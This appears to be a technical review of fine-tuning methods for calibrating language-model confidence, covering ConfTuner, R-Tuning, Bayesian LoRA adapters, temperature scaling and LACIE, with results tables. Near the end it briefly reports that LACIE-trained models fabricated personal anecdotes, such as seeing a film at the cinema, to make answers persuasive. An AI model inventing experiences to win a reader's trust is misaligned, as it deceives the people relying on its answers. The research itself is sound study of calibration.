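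Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid target numbers altogether. The model writes an answer and then "Confidence:", and at that point it has a probability *q*ᵢ for each number *i* that it could write next, from 0 to *N*. Their loss is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it picked a number using those probabilities:

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

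If an answer has a true chance η of being right, each number *i* has an expected score of (*i*/*N* − η)² + η(1 − η), as with the ordinary Brier score. The loss is a weighted average of these scores, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the number whose *i*/*N* is closest to η. For an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right, on a scale from 0 to 100, the model minimizes its expected loss by writing 67 every time.

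The loss also treats the options as numbers, so it grows with the distance from the target. Ordinary fine-tuning with a target of 80 would penalize 79 as much as 10, because each is just a different token.

Li and colleagues trained three models with LoRA at rank 8 on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from Wikipedia. They needed only one graded answer per question, and training took about four minutes on four graphics cards. The table averages the results over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training: GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning.

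| Model | ECE, original | ECE, trained | AUROC, original | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 | 53.9% | 53.3% |

Both measures improved for all three models. Accuracy fell less on average than with Uncertainty Distillation, though the two groups used different questions. On StrategyQA, however, accuracy fell consistently, by 3 to 6 points.

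Training with a proper loss did not guarantee calibration. After training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 28.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its ECE on them had fallen only from 0.631 to 0.421. Its average stated confidence must have been about 70%, even though it had trained on the same kind of question. A proper loss is lowest at the true probability, but a short training run can stop far from that minimum.

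Several of Li and colleagues' other tests are consistent with the LLaMA-2 results. On Llama-3.1-8B, ConfTuner had an average AUROC of 0.674, against 0.656 for the better of the classifiers that read the frozen model's last layer, so changing the model itself again helped slightly. When the model had to state its confidence before answering, its average AUROC fell to 0.643 and its ECE rose to 0.177, which fits the finding that the answer, as well as the question, gives a judge useful information. The trained Llama also judged GPT-4o's answers better than GPT-4o did, with an average ECE of 0.097 against 0.164.

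Li and colleagues tried adding an ordinary language-modeling loss to keep each model close to its original behavior, but this penalty was less reliable than the one Kapoor and colleagues used. On HotpotQA, it lowered Llama's ECE from 0.072 to 0.041, raised Ministral's from 0.103 to 0.180, and made little difference to Qwen's, so Li and colleagues kept it only for Llama.

The trained Llama could also express its confidence in other forms. When Li and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", which it had not been trained to do, its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the original model. They leave longer conversations, in which a model makes many claims of varying certainty, to future work. Other researchers use similar supervised training before reinforcement learning.

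### Teaching a model to say it is unsure

A model can also learn to decline questions it can't answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) observe that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because it supplies an answer to every question, including those whose answers the model never learned. They tested their alternative on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the original LLaMA and on OpenLLaMA-3B, an independent reproduction.

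The model answers every training question once. Zhang and colleagues then write out each question with its correct answer and add "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model answers a new question and then completes the sentence "I am". The researchers treat "unsure" as a refusal.

They measured how good the confidence estimates were by average precision, which sorts the answers from most to least confident and averages the accuracy of the accepted answers as the cutoff moves down the list. A higher score is better, but it also rises with overall accuracy, like the AUC in Tian and colleagues' work. They compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. ParaRel is a set of factual questions, and "new subjects" are subjects left out of training.

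| Average precision | R-Tuning, 7B | Ordinary, 7B | R-Tuning, 13B | Ordinary, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 93.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 74.6 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 59.1 | 58.2 | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 68.7 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

The 13-billion-parameter model improved greatly on three of the four tests, while the 7-billion-parameter model barely improved and did worse on ParaRel's new subjects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method works better on larger models. However, part of the gap between the method and ordinary fine-tuning at 13 billion parameters exists because ordinary fine-tuning did worse at that size than at 7 billion on two of the tests.

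Three datasets consist of questions that nobody should answer, because they rest on a false premise or mention invented things. The R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of these questions. Ordinarily fine-tuned models refused 1% to 35%, and the original models refused 2% to 28%, even though their prompts explicitly allowed refusal.

These rates don't measure whether the models also refuse questions they could have answered, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. A model can also raise its accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer by answering only the easiest ones. Average precision is better evidence here because it counts every correct answer, including those the model marked as unsure.

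The labels could encourage too much refusal. A question that the model usually gets right is marked "unsure" if its one recorded attempt failed. A variant samples ten answers to each question and marks as "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers disagree most. This variant doesn't need the correct answers to decide which questions to mark. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it raised average precision on ParaRel but lowered it on MMLU. Because the share is fixed at half, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly would still learn to call itself unsure on many questions it gets right.

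## Bayesian adapters for fine-tuning on small datasets

Most people fine-tune an open-weight model to improve its performance on a task, not its confidence estimates. Fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples can make the model overconfident. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured this with LoRA on 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The paper uses log loss, which is the average logarithmic score. Lower is better, and confident errors raise it sharply.

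| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Log loss, before | Log loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small version | 640 | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.749 | 4.757 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 78.9% | 89.2% | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 38.7% | 84.2% | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.918 | 0.092 |

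In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two words fills a blank in a sentence. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 points, but the log loss got worse. With 24% of the answers wrong, a log loss of 2.614 means that each wrong answer added almost 11 to the total on average, as if the model had given the correct word a probability of about 1 in 50,000. On MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, the model learned almost nothing but became far more confident.

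Log loss fell steeply on the two datasets with 10,000 questions, one about logic circuits and the other about matching formulas to curves. Repetition probably explains part of the difference from Winogrande. Samplawski and colleagues normally trained for 5,000 steps of four questions each, so a model went through the 640 Winogrande questions about 31 times but through a set of 10,000 only twice. After 31 passes, a model can memorize the answers and push their probabilities towards 100%.

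### Averaging over many possible adapters

Ordinary LoRA training produces one set of adapter weights. When the dataset is small, many other sets would fit it about equally well but give different answers to new questions. Bayesian methods therefore keep a probability distribution over the adapter weights, called the posterior, which favors weights that fit the training data and are plausible beforehand. To answer a question, they average the predictions of all these possible adapters:

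$$P(y\mid x,D)=\int P(y\mid x,W_0,\Delta)\,P(\Delta\mid D)\,d\Delta\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(y\mid x,W_0,\Delta_n)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer, *D* the training data, *W*₀ the frozen original weights, and Δ the adapter. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a language model, so researchers draw *N* adapters (often ten) from the distribution and average their predictions.

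Suppose four sampled adapters answer a question with two options. Three give option A a probability of 99%, and the fourth gives it 2%. Each adapter is very confident, but the average probability for A is only about 75%. If all four had given A 99%, the average would have been 99%. A single temperature cannot separate these two cases if the original model gives both questions the same probabilities, because it adjusts both by the same amount. Averaging can therefore, in principle, improve how answers rank by confidence as well as the overall level of confidence.

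This works only if the distribution has a suitable width. If it is too narrow, the sampled adapters are nearly identical and the model remains overconfident, while too wide a distribution makes their predictions vary so much that the model becomes underconfident.

### How to find the distribution

Laplace-LoRA, which its developers tested on LLaMA-2-7B, starts from an adapter that has already been trained. It places a Gaussian, or bell curve, around the trained weights:

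$$P(\Delta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\bigl(\hat\Delta,\,(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr)$$

The Gaussian is centered on the trained adapter Δ̂. The matrix *F* measures how sharply the model's fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from Δ̂. The Gaussian is narrow where the fit worsens quickly, because the data determine the weights well there, and wide where the fit hardly changes, up to a limit set by the constant λ. Laplace-LoRA then approximates the effect of small weight changes on the model's output as linear, which turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over logits. It can draw samples from the Gaussian over logits without rerunning the model for each one.

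BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) learns the distribution during training. It learns a single value for every entry of LoRA's matrix *B*, but a mean and a spread for every entry of *A*:

$$W=W_0+B\,(A_\mu+A_\sigma\odot\varepsilon)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is random noise drawn anew at each training step. The training objective measures how well the model fits the data, minus a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the learned distribution and a standard Gaussian. Without the penalty, training could improve the fit by shrinking the spread to zero, which would turn BLoB back into ordinary LoRA.

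Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) also starts from a finished adapter but sets only one number, the overall noise level. It rewrites the adapter as a set of separate components and assigns less noise to the stronger ones. A binary search then finds the largest noise level that keeps the change in log loss on a reference dataset within a small limit. Samplawski and colleagues used the training set as the reference and a limit of 0.3%. This limit may be too strict for an adapter that has memorized its training set, because the loss is then so small that even a little noise can change it by more than 0.3%.

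ScalaBL, developed by several of the researchers behind *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, has far fewer uncertain quantities than BLoB. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight simple components, and ScalaBL puts a random strength on each:

$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu+s_\sigma\odot\varepsilon)\,A$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, BLoB has to learn 32,768 spreads, while ScalaBL learns eight. Otherwise it trains in the same way.

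### Newer variants and results on LLaMA-2-7B

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random strengths with random on-off switches. Its method, DALorRA, learns the probability that each component is on, and averages over ten random on-off patterns when it answers. On Llama-3.1-8B it adds only 520 trainable numbers, compared with 2.1 million for BLoB. In the paper's tests, learning the probabilities worked better than switching off a fixed number of components at random. *BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the active components depend on the input.

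*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both of LoRA's matrices random. For each one, it draws a small random matrix (nine by nine in the main experiments), passes it through a normalizing flow, and expands it to full size with learned projections and some added noise. The flow is a learned reversible transformation that lets the small matrix's distribution take shapes other than a Gaussian.

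The table compares the ECE of LLaMA-2-7B in the two groups' experiments, which used OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with 4,957 training examples, and the small version of Winogrande.

| Method, on LLaMA-2-7B | Winogrande, Lin, Guan and colleagues | OpenBookQA, Lin, Guan and colleagues | Winogrande, Zhang, Ren and colleagues | OpenBookQA, Zhang, Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
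| Ordinary LoRA | 0.308 | 0.098 | 0.298 | 0.153 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.128 | 0.072 | not reported | not reported |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.114 | 0.357 |
| BLoB | 0.094 | 0.038 | 0.112 | 0.038 |
| TFB | not reported | not reported | 0.094 | 0.059 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.049 | 0.057 | not reported | not reported |
| DALorRA | not reported | not reported | 0.078 | 0.037 |

On Winogrande, every Bayesian method removed more than half of the calibration error. Lin, Guan and colleagues found little change in accuracy, with Bayesian-LoRA the most accurate at 70.9%, compared with 68.0% for ordinary LoRA. In Zhang, Ren and colleagues' experiments, BLoB, TFB and DALorRA were each 2.5 to 3 points less accurate than ordinary LoRA on Winogrande. On OpenBookQA, however, all three were within half a point of ordinary LoRA, and DALorRA was slightly more accurate.

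The results for Laplace-LoRA on OpenBookQA differ by a factor of ten between the two papers, although the model and dataset are the same. Samplawski and colleagues also had trouble with Laplace-LoRA on the easier ARC science questions, where their Qwen3-8B model was right 96.3% of the time but had an ECE of 0.351. Overconfidence could explain very little of that calibration error because only 3.7% of the answers were wrong, so the model must have been badly underconfident, with an average confidence below 70%. The most likely cause is that the Gaussian over the adapter weights was much too wide. Laplace-LoRA is therefore risky to use without checking its calibration on held-out questions.

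Bayesian-LoRA has a low ECE on Winogrande, but its log loss of 0.79 is worse than the 0.693 that would result from giving each of the two words 50% every time. BLoB's log loss was 0.63 and temperature scaling's was 0.68. A few extremely confident errors could cause this without affecting ECE much. The comparison with ordinary LoRA may also be too favorable to Bayesian-LoRA. Lin, Guan and colleagues write that they stopped training each method at its lowest log loss on validation data, which should have prevented a result as bad as the 2.75 they list for ordinary LoRA. They also trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct answer below 100% and so reduces overconfidence by itself.

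### Adding a calibration loss instead

Some researchers pursue the same goal by adding a calibration loss to the task training instead of using a distribution over weights. UQ4CT (2024) trains several LoRA adapters together with a small network that sets how much each one contributes. Its calibration loss pushes a confidence score computed from that network's outputs towards 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Xiao and colleagues developed RCFT, another form of this uncertainty-calibrated fine-tuning, for models already trained on human preferences.

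This approach is difficult to use on small datasets. Once a model has memorized its training questions, it answers almost all of them correctly, so a loss computed on those answers rewards confidence near 100%. The loss can train the model to be less confident only while the model still makes mistakes, or if the developers set aside some questions for computing the loss.

### Comparison with temperature scaling

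Temperature scaling is the obvious alternative to Bayesian adapters, since it needs only a trained adapter and some held-out questions. Samplawski and colleagues tested how much each method helps as the training set grows, using Qwen3-8B and nested versions of Winogrande.

| ECE by number of training questions | 160 | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
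| Temperature scaling | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.099 | 0.023 |
| BLoB | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| TFB | 0.231 | 0.199 | 0.140 | 0.041 |
| ScalaBL | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

With 10,234 training questions, ordinary LoRA was fairly well calibrated, and the differences between methods were small. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce. But they used the same number of training steps for every dataset size, so smaller sets were repeated many more times. Stopping training sooner might remove some of the error at 160 and 640 questions.

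The methods look worse on the smallest datasets when judged by Brier score. With 640 training questions, a model that was 76% accurate and always reported 76% confidence would score 0.182. Temperature scaling and ScalaBL both scored 0.183, Laplace-LoRA 0.207 and TFB 0.215. Only BLoB beat constant confidence, scoring 0.171 with accuracy one point higher. (*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* adds up the squared errors for both options, so the methods' scores given here are half the published ones.) At this size, most of the methods corrected the overall level of confidence but did little to help users identify wrong answers.

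BLoB's advantage was clearest with 2,558 training questions, where it scored 0.130 (lower is better). Temperature scaling scored 0.150, and always reporting BLoB's accuracy as the confidence scored 0.144. With 10,234 questions, BLoB, temperature scaling and ordinary LoRA all scored between 0.107 and 0.109.

In the Winogrande comparison, Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on 30,164 labelled questions, nearly 50 times as many as the small training set contains. Anyone who had that many would train on them. This advantage is probably smaller than it seems, because Shen and colleagues found that a few dozen examples can be enough to fit one temperature. Still, someone with only 160 examples would have to hold some back from training to fit a temperature, while BLoB and ScalaBL can train on all of them.

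OpenBookQA has a more realistic split, with 500 questions for fitting the temperature. On Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.056 for ordinary LoRA, 0.033 for both temperature scaling and BLoB, 0.026 for ScalaBL and 0.041 for TFB. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, temperature scaling remained competitive with BLoB and TFB.

Samplawski and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets used in most papers on Bayesian adapters, from which a current model has little left to learn. On the harder ARC questions, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They argue that in such cases a Bayesian adapter just calibrates the model on questions it could already answer, and takes a lot of compute to do so. They advise anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

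### Unfamiliar questions

Advocates of Bayesian methods expect them to do better on questions unlike the training data, because the data barely constrain the adapter there and the samples should disagree more. A common test is to fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA and test it on MMLU. The table gives the average ECE over five science and mathematics subjects for Qwen3-8B, from Samplawski and colleagues, and over computer science, engineering, law and health for LLaMA-2-7B, from Lin, Guan and colleagues.

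| Method | Qwen3-8B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.218 | 0.355 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.114 | 0.172 |
| BLoB | 0.149 | 0.192 |
| TFB | 0.168 | not reported |
| ScalaBL | 0.141 | not reported |
| Bayesian-LoRA | not reported | 0.152 |

Every method improved on ordinary LoRA, but temperature scaling fitted on OpenBookQA did better than BLoB on both models, and better than TFB and ScalaBL on the one model they were tested on. Laplace-LoRA's lead over temperature scaling is small and may come partly from the underconfidence that hurt it on easier questions, since lower confidence helps when accuracy drops. All the models were much worse calibrated here than on OpenBookQA.

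Samplawski and colleagues consider MMLU a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar data, because results on it depend heavily on what the model learned before fine-tuning. They therefore tried SLAKE, which has yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less confident in theirs. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

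They also trained models on logic circuits drawn as diagrams and tested them on the same kind of problem written as formulas. All the methods did well on this test, but none did well when trained on formulas and tested on diagrams. Using a distribution over adapter weights doesn't give a model a skill it wasn't taught in training.

### Choosing which examples to label

The strongest result for Bayesian adapters comes from active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Samplawski and colleagues began with ten labelled plots from SymbolicRegressionQA, where the model must choose the formula that produced a curve. They then repeated four steps:

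1. Train a new adapter on all the examples labelled so far.
2. Use it to score 1,000 randomly chosen unlabelled examples.
3. Label the ten with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the training set.

For ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling, the score was the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest when all options are equally likely. The Bayesian methods used a score that measures disagreement between sampled adapters:

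$$\text{score}(x)=H\bigl[\text{average prediction}\bigr]-\text{average of }H\bigl[\text{each prediction}\bigr]$$

*H* stands for entropy. In the earlier example, three adapters gave option A a probability of 99% and one gave it 2%. The average prediction, 75%, has an entropy of 0.57, but the individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.07, so the score is 0.50. If all four adapters had given A 75%, the score would be zero. The adapters would all be equally uncertain, and a label would do little to distinguish between them.

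All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better log loss than ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling. ScalaBL did especially well, and TFB and an ensemble of ten separately trained adapters also did well. BLoB, one of the best methods in the ordinary calibration tests, was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of the adapter.

However, the Bayesian methods in this experiment selected examples with a different score, and they are also better calibrated on tiny training sets whichever examples they receive. Training every method on the same randomly chosen examples would show how much of the gain comes from better selection.

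### Speed, memory and model size

Averaging over ten adapters requires running the model ten times for each question. On Winogrande with Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang, Ren and colleagues found that BLoB took 10.2 times as long to answer as ordinary LoRA, and DALorRA took 7.8 times as long. With four samples, Lin, Guan and colleagues measured ratios of 6.3 for BLoB, 4.4 for Laplace-LoRA and 2.8 for Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling adds almost no time. Training slows down less. BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA took only about 10% to 20% longer to train than ordinary LoRA, and a typical training run in Samplawski and colleagues' experiments lasted 5 to 20 minutes.

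Sampling needs hardly any extra memory if the samples run one after another. The exception is Laplace-LoRA, whose memory use during inference grew steeply with model size. Samplawski and colleagues consider this a serious barrier to using it on larger models.

An option that takes less compute is to skip the sampling and run a single pass with the average weights. The table shows how this affected the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B in Zhang, Ren and colleagues' tests.

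| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | Winogrande, ten samples | Winogrande, one pass | OpenBookQA, ten samples | OpenBookQA, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB | 0.088 | 0.148 | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| DALorRA | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 0.038 |

Ordinary LoRA had an ECE of 0.170 on Winogrande and 0.098 on OpenBookQA. Most of the improvement on OpenBookQA therefore remained without any averaging, so it must have come from training with random noise, which makes it harder for the adapter to memorize the data. On the much smaller Winogrande set, most of the improvement came from averaging.

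None of these experiments used a model close to 70 billion parameters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* tests models with up to 14 billion parameters on text and up to 8 billion on images. The largest model in Lin, Guan and colleagues' paper, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Ordinary LoRA was more accurate and better calibrated with larger Qwen3 models, so a 70-billion-parameter model may have less of this overconfidence to correct. However, the 14-billion-parameter model still had an ECE of 0.201 on Winogrande with 640 training questions.

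### Answer options and free text

These methods calibrate the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of answer options, but do not train it to write an accurate percentage for its confidence or to choose cautious words.

In one of two experiments that went beyond choosing among answer options, Lin, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured calibration over the written reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B, Bayesian-LoRA lowered expected calibration error from 0.122 to 0.058, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.107. Final-answer accuracy rose from 49.8% to 51.1%, but they don't report calibration for the final answers, so the result doesn't show whether users could tell which solutions to trust.

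Zhang, Ren and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer TriviaQA questions in its own words. They sampled several adapters, generated an answer with each, and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. DALorRA reached an ECE of 0.052 and an AUROC of 0.821, nearly identical to BLoB's 0.045 and 0.819. These are good figures, but agreement among answers sampled from a single ordinary model can also be a strong signal of correctness. The experiment compared DALorRA only with other Bayesian adapters, so it doesn't show whether sampling the weights improves on sampling answers alone.

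## Training a model on how readers take its answers

Calibrated answer probabilities don't help someone who sees only the model's text. That person judges an answer by its wording, which may include a percentage, a hedge such as "I think", or just an authoritative tone and plenty of detail. Two groups have therefore trained models on how their answers affect readers. One group modified a 70-billion-parameter model, so its experiment is the closest test of the question that Groot and Valdenegro-Toro left open.

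### A listener that judges only the wording

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, set up a game between two models. A speaker answers a trivia question in a sentence or two, and a listener decides whether to accept the answer. The listener stands in for a person who doesn't know the answer, so its prompt tells it to pretend to know nothing about the world and to judge only how the response sounds. It still tended to accept answers that it would have given itself, so the researchers also replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder. They built the training data in four steps:

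1. Mistral-7B answers each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions ten times.
2. An automatic check compares each answer with the reference answers.
3. The listener, also Mistral-7B, gives each response a probability of acceptance. Responses above the median of 66% count as accepted.
4. The researchers pair responses to the same question and mark one of each pair as preferred.

Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects tie for the highest rank. Right answers that it rejects come next, and wrong answers that it accepts come last. Pairing answers of different ranks gives five kinds of pair, with 2,757 examples of each.

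| Preferred response | Other response |
|---|---|
| Right, accepted | Right, rejected |
| Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted |
| Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
| Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
| Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected |

The last kind is odd because it trains the model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one when both sound doubtful. The second and fourth kinds instead train the model to favor right answers.

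### How preference training uses the pairs

The speaker learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). With *p*₀ for the starting model and *p* for the trained one, solving the tilting formula for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

DPO puts this expression into the usual loss for reward models, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same question, so the term with *Z* cancels. With *y*ʷ for the preferred response and *y*ˡ for the other, the loss becomes

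$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right).$$

Training needs no new samples from the model. At the start, *p* equals *p*₀, so the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.5, doubling the preferred response's probability and halving the other response's lowers the loss to 0.405.

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred response changes relative to that of the other response. The loss can therefore fall even when both become less likely, for example if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the other an eighth as likely. As a result, DPO can move probability away from both responses and towards text that appears in neither.

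### Results from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, using QLoRA at rank 16 for at most 250 steps. Llama3-70B needed four GPUs. They tested each model on 1,000 other TriviaQA questions, using the listener's probability of acceptance as the confidence. For comparison, they trained the same models on pairs of answers ranked only by correctness.

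| Model | AUROC, original | AUROC, trained on correctness only | AUROC, LACIE | ECE, original | ECE, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-70B, base | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Llama3-8B, chat | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
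| Llama3-70B, chat | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The ECE here weights every bin equally, however few answers the bin contains, and excludes questions the model declined to answer, so it isn't comparable with the ECE in other studies.

LACIE improved both measures for every model, but the gain didn't grow steadily with size. Among the base models, Llama3-70B gained the most, with AUROC rising by 0.27 compared with 0.20 and 0.15 for the smaller two. Among the chat models, the chat version of Llama3-70B gained the least, 0.09 compared with 0.16 and 0.13. One possible reason is that all the training responses came from Mistral-7B, so Llama3-70B was trained on a weaker model's mistakes and might have improved more with pairs built from its own answers.

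The chat result is more relevant to most users, and it is modest. Before training, the listener accepted 98% of the chat model's right answers, and 76% of the answers it accepted were right. After training, those figures were 87% and 79%. Given the model's accuracy, this means the listener accepted a wrong answer on about 17% of all questions, down from 23%, and a right answer on about 64%, down from 73%. At this acceptance cutoff, the training is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least one and a half times as bad as losing a right one.

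Prompting did about as well as training at this size. An untrained Llama3-70B, using Tian and colleagues' prompt for eliciting a confidence score, reached an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.12 with the same listener. The listener accepted 98% of the model's correct answers, and 81% of the answers it accepted were correct. The trained base model had a clearly better AUROC of 0.80 but declined to answer a third of the questions.

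### Refusals and lost answers

LACIE made every model decline more questions, often with a response such as "I don't know", even though none of the training responses was a refusal. This may be because DPO can raise the probability of text outside its preference pairs.

| Model | Declined, original | Declined, LACIE | Accuracy on all questions, original | Accuracy on all questions, LACIE | Accuracy when answering, original | Accuracy when answering, LACIE |
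|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.8% | 25.3% | 55% | 45% | 59% | 60% |
| Llama3-8B, base | 13.2% | 35.4% | 49% | 39% | 56% | 61% |
| Llama3-70B, base | 12.9% | 32.8% | 58% | 46% | 66% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 13.8% | 29.4% | 43% | 37% | 50% | 53% |
| Llama3-8B, chat | 2.9% | 8.5% | 62% | 57% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama3-70B, chat | 2.3% | 4.6% | 74% | 73% | 76% | 76% |

The base models lost 10 to 12 points of overall accuracy, nearly all of it through refusals, while the chat version of Llama3-70B lost only one point. The base models tended to decline questions they were more likely to get wrong. The original Llama3-70B base model answered 63.6% of the questions correctly where its trained version gave an answer, and 46.9% where the trained version declined, so almost half of the refusals replaced a correct answer.

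### Tests with people and on TruthfulQA

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to human listeners by showing five annotators the answers that the original and trained versions of the Mistral-7B base model gave to 100 trivia questions. The annotators imagined that each answer came from a quiz teammate and accepted or rejected it. The researchers dropped questions whose answers the annotators already knew, which left 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

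| Annotators' decisions | Original | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |

The annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. This was better than the result with the simulated listener, which also rejected many more of the trained model's right answers. The test was small, though, and nobody repeated it with the 70-billion-parameter model. The annotators also knew from their instructions that their team would lose a full point for accepting a wrong answer but only half a point for rejecting a right one.

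On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, a judge model rated 55% of the trained Mistral-7B's answers as truthful, compared with 27% for the original model and 39% for the version trained only on correctness. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%. Refusals generally count as uninformative, so this 9-point drop means they can explain at most about a third of the 28-point gain in truthfulness.

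The training can also reward bad habits. The speaker models often made up personal stories to support their answers, such as remembering seeing a film at the cinema. LACIE discourages these stories when they make a wrong answer convincing, but encourages them when the answer is right. The trained model could also be rude. It gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason when it correctly answered, with 100% confidence, a question about which month Pearl Harbor was attacked.

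### Scoring the forecasts of a reader

An accept-or-reject decision suits a single short answer, but a paragraph can contain many claims of varying certainty. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) address this by defining a model as linguistically calibrated if its paragraphs let a reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B towards this goal in two stages.

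The first stage, summary distillation, teaches the model to include statements of confidence. Llama 2 7B writes eight paragraphs on the same topic, and Anthropic's Claude 2 summarizes them into one. A claim that appears in most of the eight paragraphs is stated with high confidence in the summary, and a claim that appears in only one is stated with low confidence. The researchers then fine-tune Llama 2 7B on 10,000 such summaries so that it can write a similar paragraph in one attempt.

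The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph on the topic of a TriviaQA question without seeing the question in its original form. A reader then uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. In one example, the trained model's paragraph gave a 75% chance that a book about a boy hiding in an apple barrel was *Treasure Island*, 15% that it was *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, and 5% that it was *Tom Sawyer*. The correct answer is *Treasure Island*, so if a reader adopted these numbers, the reward would be log 0.75, or −0.29. If the answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the reward would have been −1.90. A paragraph that named only the wrong book would have received about −9.2, the lowest reward the researchers allowed.

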